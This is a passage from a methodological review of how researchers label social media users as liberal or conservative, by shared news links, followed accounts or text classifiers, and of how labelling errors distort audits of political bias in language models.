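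*Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search* (Robertson, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) used party registration instead. It compared the fraction of registered Republicans who shared a website on Twitter with the fraction of registered Democrats who did, and removed websites with fewer than 50 shares. Comparing fractions prevents the larger group from skewing the result. Suppose a panel has 3,000 Democrats and 1,000 Republicans, and 10% of each group share a weather site. Three-quarters of the people sharing it are Democrats, so an average over sharers would place the site on the left. Comparing the fractions correctly places it in the middle, because they are equal.

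To compute an audience-based score, researchers must first know or guess the politics of some people. Stanford News (2019) describes a score based on 44,000 Twitter users whom Harvard researchers had labelled liberal or conservative by whether they retweeted Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump. An auditor who uses this score relies on a proxy derived from another proxy, so mistakes in the retweet labels carry over into the link labels.

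Language models can also supply the scores. Hernandes and Corsi asked GPT-4 to rate news sites on a seven-point scale, giving it only their web addresses. Its ratings correlated at 0.89 with those of Media Bias/Fact Check, but it declined to rate two-thirds of the sites, especially obscure and centrist ones. Leaving out centrist sites makes people look more partisan than they are. Someone who shares four centrist sites (0) and one left-wing site (−2) averages −0.4, but scores −2 if the centrist sites have no rating.

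That test used a 2023 version of GPT-4. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025) asks a model many questions about an outlet's politics and reliability and combines the answers into a prediction. The answers still come from what the model learned about the outlet in training, so predictions for obscure sites are likely to remain weak. Using such ratings in an alignment audit is also partly circular, because a language model's ratings of what counts as left-wing help define the groups the auditor uses to test language models. With GPT-4 the effect would have been small, since its ratings were on average only 0.08 of a step to the left of the human ones.

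### One label from start to finish

Rao, Morstatter and colleagues (2020), in *Political Partisanship and Anti-Science Attitudes in Online Discussions about Covid-19*, built a version of the method later used in an alignment audit. They began with 27 million tweets about the pandemic by 2.4 million users in the United States. Their political scale scored more than 300 liberal websites −1 and more than 250 conservative ones +1. They left moderate and centrist sites off this scale and used them in a second one, which ran from moderate to hardline. A third scale ran from pro-science to anti-science.

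About 169,000 users, or 7%, had shared at least one site on the political list. The researchers kept only those with at least three rated links on every scale, which left 18,700 users, or 0.8%. Users therefore got a political label from their links only if they also shared science or pseudoscience sites, and those who did may not be typical of liberals or conservatives.

The researchers labeled users with the bottom 30% of political scores as liberals and those with the top 30% as conservatives. Most users scored near one end of the scale or the other, with more at the conservative end, so the cut-offs were about −0.33 for liberals and exactly 1 for conservatives. A user who shared two liberal links and one conservative link averages −0.33 and counts as a liberal. A user with the reverse mix averages +0.33 but does not count as a conservative, because that label requires every political link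 to be conservative. Even one liberal link among a hundred disqualifies the user.

The two groups are therefore not comparable. The conservative group contains people who share only conservative sites, while the liberal group includes people who take up to a third of their links from the opposing side. The cut-offs also depend on who else is in the sample. With more liberals in the dataset, the cut-off for the bottom 30% would have been further to the left, and some users labelled liberal would have lost the label without posting anything different. The journal version, *Political Partisanship and Antiscience Attitudes in Online Discussions About COVID-19* (Rao, Morstatter and colleagues, 2021), reports that other thresholds did not qualitatively change the results.

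The researchers labeled everyone else from the text of their tweets. They joined each user's tweets into one document, removed links, hashtags and account names, and converted the remaining words into 700 numbers that represent the wording. They then trained a classifier to predict a user's link-based class from these numbers, and applied it to all 2.4 million users.

The classifier's 95.1% accuracy is weak evidence of how many users have the right label, because it measures agreement with the link scores. Reproducing a wrong link score counted as a success. The test also covered only 12,425 users from the two ends of the scale. It left out the middle third of scored users and the 93% of users who had no link score because they had shared no political site. The classifier is needed to label these users, who probably write less distinctively about politics.

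*Pandemic Culture Wars* (Rao, Guo and colleagues, 2023), one of two later papers that changed the rules, scores websites as 0 for left, 0.25 for centre-left, 0.5 for centre, 0.75 for centre-right and 1 for right. Users at or below 0.4 are labelled liberal and those at or above 0.6 conservative, so the cutoffs are now symmetric around the centre. Moderates no longer have a separate category. The classifier was trained only on users outside the middle band, but it sorted all 2.1 million users into 1.6 million liberals and 500,000 conservatives.

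Rao, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Polarized Online Discourse on Abortion*, did the same for 1.1 million users and labelled 79% of them liberal.

Both papers compared their labels with labels based on the accounts people follow, which is a better test than agreement with the link scores. In the pandemic data, about 35,000 users had both kinds of label, and the F1 score was 0.75. F1 combines the share of a group's labels that are right with the share of its members found, and 1 is perfect. In the abortion data, the labels agreed with two follow-based methods for 83% and 81% of users. But if the compared users were also 79% liberal, labeling everyone liberal would have been about as accurate.

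In another check on the abortion data, states with more users labelled conservative also had a higher conservative vote share, with a correlation of 0.79. This supports using the labels to measure a state's political leaning, but it doesn't show that they are right for individuals, since errors in both directions can cancel out within a state.

### An audit of emotional tone

He and his colleagues used this labelling method to study whose emotional and moral tone language models share. They collected tweets on 26 COVID-19 topics and 24 abortion topics, and had 36 models write 2,000 tweets on each topic. One classifier scored all the tweets, human and generated, for 11 emotions such as anger, joy and optimism. Another scored them for moral themes such as care, fairness and loyalty.

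For each topic, the researchers compared the mix of emotions in a model's tweets with the mix in liberals' tweets and in conservatives' tweets. They first adjusted the emotion scores so that confusing joy with love counts as a smaller error than confusing joy with anger. The similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, averaged over topics. As a benchmark, they calculated the same score between liberals and conservatives. A model below the benchmark is less like either group than the two groups are like each other.

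Nearly all the models fell below it. On COVID-19, every model was closer to liberals than to conservatives, and the differences were statistically significant. The differences on abortion were not significant. The researchers suggest that models learned about COVID-19 largely from social media, where liberals dominated, whereas people have argued about abortion for decades and in many places besides social media.

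Telling models to write as a liberal or as a conservative brought 8 of the 12 instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow requests) closer to the intended group on COVID-19. Writing as a conservative helped more, and often brought a model closer to both groups. But all 12 stayed closer to liberals than to conservatives, whichever side they were told to imitate.

These models were from the GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 generation. The newer models in Törnberg and Schimmel's audit did shift toward Republicans when the asker claimed to be one, but that audit compared survey answers, so we can't infer from it whether the tone of newer models has changed.

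He et al. chose the labelling method partly because tweets in both datasets often link to news articles, which they regard as reliable signs of political leaning. They also wanted public data that others could check. But in the earlier COVID-19 data, only 7% of users had shared a site on the political list, so only a small minority could have been labelled directly from their links.

### What label errors could do to the result

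He et al. describe their labels as based on the websites that users share, but the method they cite also includes the text classifier. Their COVID-19 data has the same 270 million tweets and 2.1 million users as *Pandemic Culture Wars*, a paper by an overlapping team. *Pandemic Culture Wars* gives every user a label, so the text classifier very probably supplied most of the labels in the audit too.

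If so, the label and the outcome come from the same source. The classifier used the wording of people's tweets to label them conservative, and the emotion detector then scored the same people's tweets for anger. If angry wording makes a conservative label more likely, the groups look further apart in tone than they are, as in the earlier example of angry liberals. A classifier trained on the abortion tweets can also easily learn people's position on abortion instead of their ideology, and would then label a conservative who supports abortion rights as a liberal.

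Errors unrelated to tone would do the opposite and make the groups look more alike. Because most of the tweets come from users labelled liberal, even a very low error rate could fill the conservative group with liberals' tweets. The table shows what would happen if 2% of liberals' tweets carried a conservative label and there were no errors in the other direction:

| Topic | Tweets labelled liberal | Tweets labelled conservative | Share of conservative-labelled tweets really by liberals |
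|---|---|---|---|
| Maternal health and abortion | 368,214 | 7,919 | 95% |
| Women's reproductive rights and abortion | 3,924,108 | 160,381 | 50% |
| COVID-19 vaccine administration | 1,233,436 | 170,415 | 15% |
| COVID-19 mask mandates | 323,600 | 77,570 | 9% |
| COVID-19 lab leak | 5,066 | 4,454 | 2% |
| Fetal rights debate | 216,710 | 309,476 | 1% |

The 2% rate is only an illustration, but it is much lower than the 17% to 19% of users whose link-and-text labels disagreed with their follow-based ones. The imbalance is greatest in several abortion topics, so mixing could be one reason the audit found a gap on COVID-19 but not on abortion, alongside the explanation He and colleagues give.

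Both kinds of error can distort the benchmark. Suppose the true distance between liberals' and conservatives' tweets is 0.10, which makes the benchmark 0.90. Random errors with an attenuation factor of 0.6 would shrink the distance to about 0.06 and raise the benchmark to 0.94. A model scoring 0.92 would then seem less like either group than the groups are like each other, when it is actually more like them. If the classifier instead sorted people partly by tone, the measured benchmark would be too low, and even more models would score below the true benchmark than below the measured one. Without independent labels for some of these users, we can't tell which effect is larger.

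Some of the findings do not depend on the labels. On mask mandates, GPT-3.5 and a Llama 2 chat model expressed much less anger and disgust, and much more optimism, than either group. Relabeling people would not change how angry the human tweets are overall, so the models' responses were more positive than the tweets even if some labels are wrong. The claim that the models were closer to liberals does depend on accurate labels.

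### When a link misleads

A link does not show whether the person who shared it agrees with the article, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check this. A liberal who posts three articles from conservative sites, each with a furious rebuttal, gets the most conservative score possible. In an audit of tone, the rebuttals count as conservative anger, so the labelling error is again related to the outcome. Studies of who gets punished for spreading misinformation have a more direct problem, since the same link can both determine a person's political label and count as the offence.

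Ratings of mainstream outlets cause a different error. The 2020 list puts CNN in the hardline category, along with the Huffington Post on the left and One America News on the right. Under the 2023 rules, a user who links only to *The New York Times*, which the main rating services place on the centre-left, scores 0.25 and is labelled liberal. Some of these users are liberals, but others are linking to a large newspaper because it reported a story first. An audit could therefore compare people who share conservative sites with a "liberal" group that includes many ordinary news readers, which would make a model that writes like a newspaper look liberal.

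Outlets and their audiences also change. The Facebook scores are based on links shared between July 2014 and January 2015, so an auditor who applies them to recent posts assumes that the same kinds of people still share the same sites. Editorial ratings can instead be newer than the links they are used to score. He and colleagues consulted Media Bias/Fact Check in May 2023 to score links from as early as January 2020, so if an outlet had changed in the meantime, its older links received the later rating.

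People can change too, although Rao and colleagues found little sign of it. Among 3,000 users who tweeted throughout the study, the average political score moved by 0.09 between the first two periods of about two weeks and by only 0.02 between the last two. But each score averaged all the links a user had shared so far, so new links affected it less and less, and the changes would have tended to shrink even if people's sharing habits had not become more stable.

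Most people in these datasets share too little news to get a score, so an auditor who labels only those who share enough risks selection bias. Adding a text classifier, as Rao and colleagues did, allows the auditor to label the others too, but those labels are less certain.

### Five links and a zero midpoint

Nogara, Samieyan Sahneh and colleagues (2025), in *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky*, labelled users by the links they posted, without a text classifier, which makes the effect of each rule easier to see. They studied Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, for 56 days around its opening to the public in February 2024. They used Media Bias/Fact Check to score websites from −3 (extreme left) to +3 (extreme right), then calculated an average score for each user who had posted at least five links to rated sites. Users with a negative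 average were labelled left-leaning, those with exactly zero centrist, and those with a positive average right-leaning. By these rules, 74.6% of the users were left-leaning, 18.2% centrist and 7.2% right-leaning.

These percentages describe a small and unusual part of the platform. Only 8.7% of posts contained a link, and 13.6% of those had a political rating, so the labels are based on about 1.2% of all posts. Three of the five largest communities, which together include about 60% of users in the dataset, mostly shared art and cartoons. Few of their members are likely to have posted five rated news links, so the percentages don't show that three-quarters of all Bluesky users lean left.

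Nogara and colleagues call the zero midpoint "inherently arbitrary", and it leaves very little room for centrists. Five links to centrist sites and one to a centre-left newspaper make a user left-leaning. The table applies three sets of cut-offs to the same link histories, ignoring other requirements such as the science links in the 2020 study:

| Six links posted | Rao and colleagues, 2020 | Rao and colleagues, 2023 | Nogara and colleagues |
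|---|---|---|---|
| 4 left, 2 right | −0.33, liberal | 0.33, liberal | −0.67, left |
| 2 left, 4 right | +0.33, no label | 0.67, conservative | +0.67, right |
| 6 centre-left | no score | 0.25, liberal | −1, left |
| 5 centre, 1 centre-left | no score | 0.46, no label | −0.17, left |
| 6 centre | no score | 0.50, no label | 0, centre |

Raising the minimum number of links would normally make labels more reliable, but with this midpoint it would also reduce the number of centrists, even if nobody's reading habits changed. For example, a balanced reader whose links go 80% to centrist sites, 10% to centre-left sites and 10% to centre-right ones has a 43% chance of averaging exactly zero with five links. The chance falls to 20% with 20 links and to about 9% with 100.

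Bluesky's left-leaning majority doesn't depend on the exact midpoint. The median scores of its largest communities lay between −0.67 and −1, in line with the platform as a whole. The 2023 cut-off for liberals is −0.4 on this scale, so at least half of the scored users would probably count as liberal under that rule too. The label depends much more on the ratings of a few large outlets. A user who shares only centre-left sites scores −1, and *The New York Times* was among the most-shared reliable sources. If Media Bias/Fact Check had rated it one step to the right, users who linked only to it would have counted as centrists.

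## Labels from the accounts people follow

The accounts people follow on Twitter (now X) and similar networks can reveal their politics, even if they never post about politics or share a news link. Auditors turn these follows into labels either by counting the politicians of each party that a user follows or by fitting a statistical model that places users and politicians on the same left-right scale. A person's estimated position on such a scale is called an ideal point.

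### Counting politicians

A typical counting rule requires a user to follow a minimum number of accounts on one side and none on the other. *Who Leads?*, which compared the issues that members of Congress and the public tweet about, drew its Republican supporters from users who followed at least three Republicans in Congress and no Democrats.

Such labels are easy to produce and check, but they treat all politicians alike. Pew Research Center's *Differences in How Democrats and Republicans Behave on Twitter* (2020) linked the accounts of 3,518 American adults to their survey answers. It found that 35% of Republicans and 13% of Democrats followed Donald Trump's personal account. Pew's figures imply that the sample had roughly two Democrats for every Republican, so about four in ten of the Democrats and Republicans who followed Trump were Democrats. Following an obscure Republican member of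 Congress is probably much better evidence of being a Republican than following Trump is.

A rule that allows no follows on the other side is also more likely to exclude people who follow many politicians. In *Most users do not follow political elites on Twitter*, Wojcieszak, Casas and colleagues (2022) found that about 10% of the partisan accounts that liberals and conservatives followed belonged to the other side. If each follow independently had a 10% chance of being on the other side, 81% of people with two follows would pass the rule, but only 53% of those with six and 12% of those with twenty. The real losses are smaller because some people follow only their own side, however many accounts they follow. Still, the rule tends to drop politically curious people and keep those with short or one-sided lists.

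### A model of who follows whom

Barberá (2015), in *Birds of the Same Feather Tweet Together*, replaced counting with a model. It assumes that people prefer to follow politicians whose views are close to their own, since attention is limited and disagreeable posts are unpleasant to read. The probability that user i follows political account j is

P(i follows j) = logit⁻¹(αj + βi − γ(θi − φj)²)

where

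- αj is the account's popularity;
- βi is the user's interest in politics, which raises the chance of following any political account;
- θi is the user's ideal point and φj is the account's;
- γ sets how quickly the chance falls as the distance between them grows;
- logit⁻¹(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Researchers observe only who follows whom. The model estimates the other quantities by searching for values that make the observed follows likely.

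Suppose there are two accounts, a famous liberal at −1 with popularity 1 and a less famous conservative at +1 with popularity 0. Set γ to 1 and the user's interest to 0. A user at −1 follows the liberal with probability 0.73 and the conservative with probability 0.02. For a user at 0, the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.27, and for a user at +1 they are 0.05 and 0.50. If these three positions are equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule gives the following probabilities for a user's position:

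| The user follows | At −1 (liberal) | At 0 (moderate) | At +1 (conservative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the liberal | 65% | 33% | 2% |
| Only the conservative | 1% | 22% | 77% |
| Both | 8% | 78% | 14% |
| Neither | 24% | 33% | 43% |

A counting rule would give no label to someone who follows both accounts, but the model places that person in the middle. It also assigns +1 a higher probability than −1 for this user, because following a famous liberal is weaker evidence than following a less famous conservative. Following neither account reveals little. The full model also estimates each user's interest, so low interest can explain an empty list.

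Barberá used 318 American political accounts, each with more than 5,000 followers. He first estimated the accounts' positions from 10,000 users who followed at least ten of them and then placed the remaining users one at a time.

The model uses only the distances between positions, so moving every position by the same amount, or swapping left and right, would not change its predictions. Barberá therefore had to fix the scale, and he set zero at the average user in his sample, which is not necessarily the political centre.

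Researchers who want groups must then choose where to divide the scale. *Ideological asymmetries in online hostility, intimidation, obscenity, and prejudice* divides it at zero, which makes everyone either liberal or conservative. Wojcieszak and colleagues counted users below 0 as liberal, those from 0 to 1.2 as moderate and those above 1.2 as conservative. So a user at 0.6 is a conservative in the first study and a moderate in the second. Freelon (2019), in *Tweeting Left, Right & Center*, used four segments, from extreme left to extreme right, and had none for the centre.

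### How well the scores match known politics

For members of Congress, Barberá's scores correlated with scores based on their votes at 0.94 in the House and 0.95 in the Senate. Within each party the correlations were lower, 0.55 for Republicans and 0.61 for Democrats. The method therefore separates the parties much better than it distinguishes a moderate Republican from a hardline one.

Barberá also checked the scores of ordinary users. Those who called themselves conservative in their profiles generally scored to the right of self-described moderates, who scored to the right of self-described liberals, though the groups overlapped. State averages correlated more strongly with the share of residents with liberal opinions (0.88) than with Barack Obama's share of the 2012 vote (0.79), which suggests that the scale measures ideology more than party.

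He then matched 2,707 users to records of campaign donations and found that 98% of those on the left of the scale had given to Democrats and 90% of those on the right had given to Republicans. If these figures are treated as predictive values, the attenuation factor is 0.88, so random errors would shrink a gap by only 12%. But campaign donors are unusually committed and probably easier to classify than most users.

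Barberá matched another 2,462 users to Ohio's voter file. Most registered Republicans had scores to the right of most registered Democrats, and people who had repeatedly registered as Democrats were even more liberal. This check also favours committed partisans, because Ohio takes a voter's party from the primary they vote in, and people who skip primaries have no party on file. In *Regional and temporal patterns of partisan polarization during the COVID-19 pandemic*, 917 (64%) of the 1,431 Twitter users matched to Ohio's records belonged to neither major party.

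Matching users to voter files also leaves out people whose names are too common or who don't use their real names. *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation* (2025) linked nearly one million Twitter accounts to voter records. Women made up 38% of the matched users but 47% of the Twitter users in a Pew survey, so accuracy figures from matched samples may describe men better than women.

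Barberá's article does not report the percentage of Ohio voters classified correctly, and it is not the source of the 78% accuracy on about 42,000 users sometimes quoted for his method. The most likely source is a follow-up that scored 3.8 million users, *Tweeting From Left to Right* (Barberá, Jost and colleagues, 2015), but this is uncertain, so 78% is a rough value. An accuracy of 78% gives the attenuation factor of 0.56 from the earlier examples, well below the 0.88 for the donors.

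### CommunityLM's two thresholds

In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) labelled Twitter users as Democrats or Republicans by counting the political accounts they followed. They then trained one copy of GPT-2, a small early language model, on the Democrats' tweets and another on the Republicans'. An auditor could test which copy a chatbot resembles more, but any errors in labelling the users would carry over into that benchmark.

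The researchers started with 1,074,650 active users in the United States and a list of 473 Democratic and 457 Republican politicians. They labeled users as Democrats if they followed at least six of the Democratic politicians and none of the Republicans, and as Republicans if they followed at least two of the Republican politicians and none of the Democrats. This rule produced 182,788 Democrats and 72,186 Republicans, together 24% of the users, and left the other 76% unlabeled.

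Jiang and colleagues chose these thresholds to match the ratio of Democrats to Republicans on Twitter, which they took to be 69% to 26%, or 2.65 to 1. Their labels came close, at 2.53 to 1. But the Pew report they cite gives those percentages for the most active tenth of tweeters, not for all users. Their sample excluded people who rarely tweet, so the target may not be far off. However, matching the ratio does not show that individual users were labeled correctly.

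The unequal thresholds also make the two groups unequally reliable, because neutral users who follow only a few politicians can enter only the Republican group. If people follow politicians for the news and are equally likely to pick each one from either party, those who follow two have a 25% chance of being labeled Republican and no chance of being labeled Democrat. Those who follow six have a 1.6% chance of each label.

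A lower threshold for Republicans might make sense if they followed fewer accounts in general. According to Pew, the median Republican followed 71 accounts and the median Democrat 126. Among the most active tweeters, though, the numbers were almost identical, at 582 and 580.

The follow lists are also 22 to 37 months newer than the tweets. The researchers collected tweets from January 2019 to 10 April 2020, but read the follow lists in February 2022. Some users may have changed sides in that time. Twitter had also suspended Trump's account in January 2021, so his account, which more Republicans followed in 2020 than any other, could no longer count toward anyone's label.

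Jiang and colleagues balanced the training data by using about 4.76 million tweets from each side. This gives the parties equal weight, but a person with 1,000 tweets in the data still counts as much as 100 people with ten each. In Pew's sample, the most active tenth of users wrote 92% of the tweets. The benchmark's accuracy therefore depends mostly on whether the labels are right for the people who tweet the most.

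### What the 97% measures

Jiang and colleagues tested their models against an American National Election Studies survey of 3,080 adults, who in April 2020 had rated 16 public figures and 14 groups, such as labour unions and feminists, from 0 to 100. For each of the 30 items, both models completed a phrase such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times, and a classifier scored each completion as negative, neutral or positive. The researchers predicted that the party whose model had the higher average score for an item would also have rated it higher in the survey. With the best wording of the phrase, 97.3% of these predictions were right over five runs, or on average about 29 of the 30 items.

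Always answering "Democrats" would get 21 of the 30 items right, or 70%. Two simpler methods did nearly as well as the best result, with 28 right each. One used no language model and averaged the sentiment of the labelled tweets that mentioned each item. The other used GPT-3, a larger model that had seen none of the labelled tweets, with prompts that began "As a Democrat" or "As a Republican". By prompting GPT-3 this way, an auditor could come within about one item of the best result without labelling anyone.

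The test is also insensitive to random labelling errors, because it depends only on which party rates an item higher. If only 60% of the tweets in each group came from true members of that party, the attenuation factor would be 0.2, which would shrink gaps by 80% but leave their direction unchanged. The smallest gap in the survey, 5.5 points for Asian people, would become 1.1 points, and the same party would still give the higher rating. With enough generated text to detect such small differences, the models could score close to 100% even if 40% of the tweets were mislabelled.

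So the result supports using the labels to tell which party likes something more. It does not show that the models reproduce the size of a partisan gap, the range of opinion within a party or the views of people who got no label. The models may miss that last group's views, since both rated the politician Andrew Yang highly, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to Twitter users being an unrepresentative sample.

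The researchers found that 65% of the tweets the Republican model generated and 70% of those the Democratic model generated also appeared in the training data, so the models were largely repeating what the labelled users had written.

### People who follow no politicians

Wojcieszak and colleagues measured how many people such methods leave out. They checked whether 1.4 million randomly chosen Twitter users followed any of 2,624 politicians, commentators and news organisations. Almost 60% followed none, and only 23% followed three or more. The researchers could calculate a Barberá score for just 13%.

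That 13% accounted for 86% of the times users in the sample shared posts by these politicians, commentators and news organisations. Low coverage therefore matters less for an audit that compares a model with political tweets than for one meant to describe what liberals and conservatives think.

Barberá's sample was even more selective. He began with 32.9 million followers of American political accounts and kept 301,537, under 1%. Many of the others were inactive, automated or outside the United States. But he also required users to follow at least three political accounts and to have posted at least three tweets mentioning Obama or Mitt Romney, the 2012 presidential candidates, which excluded real users who cared less about politics. Even in this sample, the people nearest the middle made up almost 40% of users but wrote only 21% of the tweets about the candidates.

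An auditor can label more people by using all the accounts they follow. Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues did this in *Quantifying Search Bias* (2017) to audit Twitter's search results for political bias. They built a profile of each user from the topics of the accounts the user followed, such as sport, technology or politics, and compared it with the typical profiles of known Democrats and Republicans. They labelled the user neutral if the profile was almost equally similar to both.

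The method could label 91% of users who stated their politics in their profiles, and it was right for 89% of the Democrats it labelled and 83% of the Republicans. It did worse on less partisan people. It assigned more than half of the users whom human raters placed near the middle to a party, twice as often to the Democrats as to the Republicans. *I Won the Election!* (2021) later compared its labels with one researcher's judgement of 200 other accounts, and the two agreed on 79% of the randomly chosen users.

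Broader coverage brings a different kind of error. Sport had more weight in the typical Republican profile, while technology and entertainment had more in the typical Democratic one, so a Democrat who mainly follows athletes could get a Republican label. Such errors would matter little in an audit of opinions about taxes, but in an audit of how a model discusses sport, they would be related to the outcome.

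### Follows that mean something else

People also follow politicians to keep up with the news or to watch their opponents. In Pew's 2020 data, 18% of Democrats followed at least one of then-President Trump's accounts. Democrats were about as likely to follow him as to follow Joe Biden, their own candidate. A rule that excludes anyone who follows an account on the other side would have removed nearly a fifth of Democrats because of Trump's accounts alone.

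Some of these followers probably follow the accounts to argue with them. Wojcieszak and colleagues found that when users shared a post from the other side and added a comment, the comment was negative 63% of the time.

Barberá's model uses the same γ for everyone, so it assumes that distance discourages liberals and conservatives equally. Self-reports cast some doubt on this. In another Pew study, as reported by Engadget, roughly 40% of Democrats but only 20% of Republicans said they mostly followed accounts with political beliefs similar to their own. If Republicans are more willing to follow opponents, the model will place them too close to the centre. But Wojcieszak and colleagues found almost no difference in whom people actually followed, and about 89% of the partisan accounts each side followed were on its own side. The survey answers may reflect how people perceive the accounts they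 follow, or the many other accounts on their lists.

An account's political affiliation can also change while it keeps its followers. When Trump took office in 2017, Twitter transferred the followers of the presidential account, @POTUS, from Obama to him. Tulsi Gabbard served in Congress as a Democrat until 2021 and joined the Republican Party in 2024. A counting rule that uses an old list of politicians would count a conservative who followed her last year as following a Democrat, and withhold the Republican label. Re-estimating Barberá's model can move an account's position, but the new position still partly reflects people who followed the account for its earlier views and never unfollowed it.

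A label can be correct for a person but still describe their individual tweets poorly. Kulshrestha and colleagues had human raters judge the slant of 881 tweets from searches about the 2016 presidential race. Strongly slanted tweets mostly came from users with the same leaning, but the user's label was of little or no use for predicting the slant of weakly slanted tweets. An audit that compares a model's writing with tweets by users labeled conservative may therefore include many tweets with nothing conservative in them.

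### More than two parties

Counting rules suit a country with two parties. In the Netherlands, which has many, an auditor would have to decide which parties' politicians a person can follow and still be labelled left-wing. A voter choosing between two parties with similar positions might also follow politicians from both.

Barberá's model can handle several parties, and in five European countries it placed most of them in roughly the same order as expert surveys did. Its mistakes mainly involved parties at the extremes. It put the Dutch Socialist Party, the Dutch right-wing Party for Freedom and Germany's Die Linke closer to the centre than experts did. In Britain, the Liberal Democrats almost overlapped with the Conservatives, perhaps because they were governing together at the time.

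Barberá suggests that a single scale may merge separate dimensions. Economic and social views are correlated closely enough in the United States for one scale to work, but not in much of Europe. *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?* therefore uses two dimensions for French users, left-right position and hostility toward elites and institutions.

Scores from different countries are not directly comparable, because Barberá estimated each country's scale separately. If an auditor finds that a model is closer to users above +1 in both Spain and Germany, the model may still favour different politics in each country.

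### Follower data after Twitter

These methods need follow lists, which used to be easy to get. In 2012, Barberá could download the complete follower lists of all 318 American accounts through Twitter's API. The company ended free academic access in 2023. *Election Polls on Social Media* (2024) used Barberá's method to estimate the politics of people involved in Twitter polls, but it reports that collecting follows for its large general sample of users was infeasible because of API rate limits and the loss of academic access.

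Researchers have since fallen back on old datasets. *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?* appeared in 2026 but uses French follower data from 2019. Such data can still show whether a method works, but an audit that uses it as a benchmark compares a current model with people as they were seven years earlier and leaves out everyone who joined the platform later.

Bluesky makes its follow data public, so researchers can again collect whole networks. *Who Leads in the Shadows?* (2025) mapped 15,015 follows among 219 accounts of Democrats in Congress, and *PolitiSky24* (2025) combined posts and network connections for users who discussed American politics around the 2024 election. But Barberá's positions for Twitter accounts don't apply to Bluesky, because they reflect who followed those accounts on Twitter. An auditor would have to estimate and validate new ones.

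Follows on Bluesky may also be weaker evidence, because users can follow everyone on a "starter pack", a ready-made list of accounts, with one click. Barberá's model treats each follow as a separate decision, so a user who follows a pack of 50 progressive accounts would get a very precise liberal score from a single choice.

The scarcity of conservatives is harder to fix. In the link-based labels of Nogara and colleagues, only 9% of the users who leaned left or right leaned right. In such a sample, most of the users that a method with 78% accuracy labelled right-leaning would actually lean left.

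## Labels inferred from writing, and how the online labels compare

Auditors who cannot get follow lists, and whose datasets contain few news links, can still infer labels from what people write. Almost everyone in a collection of posts has written something, so labels from text can cover far more people than labels from links or follows.

The simplest method is to search profiles for words such as "conservative" or "progressive". A match can mislead because people also use such words about their opponents, as in "Can't stand liberals!", a profile quoted in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter* (Cohen and Ruths, 2013). Cohen and Ruths therefore checked every match by hand.

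A classifier is trained on posts by people who already have a label, and learns which words and phrases separate the two groups. It also learns the mistakes in those labels, as the classifier that Rao and colleagues trained on link scores would have.

An auditor can ask a large language model for a writer's politics without needing any labelled posts. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to sort 168,591 posts that contained at least one of 253 political keywords. The model assigned no political leaning to about 61% of them, so a post containing a political word often reveals nothing about its author's politics.

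Accuracy also depends on the test. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) checked a Llama 3.3 model on two sets of political statements, and the model scored 98% on one and 84.5% on the other. Both sets consist of statements that take a side, which are easier to label than most of what people post.

### What a language model can tell from ordinary posts

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*. They gave texts on all kinds of subjects to GPT-4o and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and asked whether each writer was closer to the Republicans or the Democrats. The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

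Some of the texts came from Debate.org, a site where two members argue for and against a proposition. The researchers used 22,265 arguments by 3,511 members who had named one of the two parties in their profile, about half of them Republicans. The site had 42,906 debaters, so only 8% of them have this reference label.

On Reddit, a network of discussion forums, members do not state a party, so the reference label is itself a proxy. Lee and colleagues sampled 1,000 people from each of two forums, r/Conservative and r/democrats, whose comments there had earned more upvotes than downvotes on average. They then collected up to 100 of each person's recent comments from outside the two forums. To check the labels, five of the researchers read 50 comments from the two forums and guessed each writer's party. Their individual guesses matched the forum 85% of the time, and their majority vote 92%.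 This shows that the comments sound partisan, but nobody asked the commenters which party they supported.

The table shows GPT-4o's macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two parties. Guessing would score about 0.5. The figures come from a check on half of the users in which the researchers removed general-topic texts that looked political.

| What GPT-4o's label is based on | Debate.org | Reddit |
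|---|---|---|
| One text | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| All of a person's texts, by majority vote | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| All of a person's texts, weighted by confidence | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Only the person's highest-confidence texts | 0.73 | 0.85 |

When two groups are equal in size and have the same error rate, macro F1 equals accuracy. A score of 0.65 then gives an attenuation factor of 0.30, so a true gap of 10 points in an audit would appear as 3 points. With a score of 0.85, it would appear as 7 points.

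Confidence weighting counts a Democratic guess as 0 and a Republican guess as 1, multiplies each guess by its confidence, and divides the total by the sum of the confidences. Suppose GPT-4o labels four of a user's texts Republican with confidence 1 and a fifth Democratic with confidence 5. A majority vote labels the user a Republican. The weighted average is 4/9, or 0.44, which rounds to 0 and labels the user a Democrat. Weighting helps because GPT-4o did little better than chance on its least confident texts but scored above 0.8 on its most confident ones.

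Having more texts per user helps less than it would if GPT-4o's errors were independent. Reddit users had about 23 texts each, where a text is everything a person wrote in one forum. If GPT-4o were right about 63% of texts and its errors were independent, a majority vote over 23 texts would be right for 89% of users. The actual score was 0.73. Part of the shortfall may be because some users had few texts, but it also suggests that errors repeat across a user's texts. A Republican who sounds like a Democrat in one forum probably does so in others.

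How well a model can infer a person's political leaning depends on the subject they are writing about. Using each person's highest-confidence texts, GPT-4o scored 0.75 on Debate.org's political debates, 0.74 on religion, 0.70 on science and 0.69 on health. It did worse on sport, music, fashion and films. It generally did better on subjects that were closer in content to politics and on those that shared more participants with it. The words associated with high confidence included openly political ones, such as "abortion" and "tax", as well as "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift".

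This matters to an auditor who labels people separately for each subject. If the groups are the same size and labeling errors are random, a score of 0.74 on religion shrinks a true 10-point gap to 4.8 points, while a score of 0.60 on another subject would shrink it to 2. The model would seem more biased on religion only because the religion labels are more accurate.

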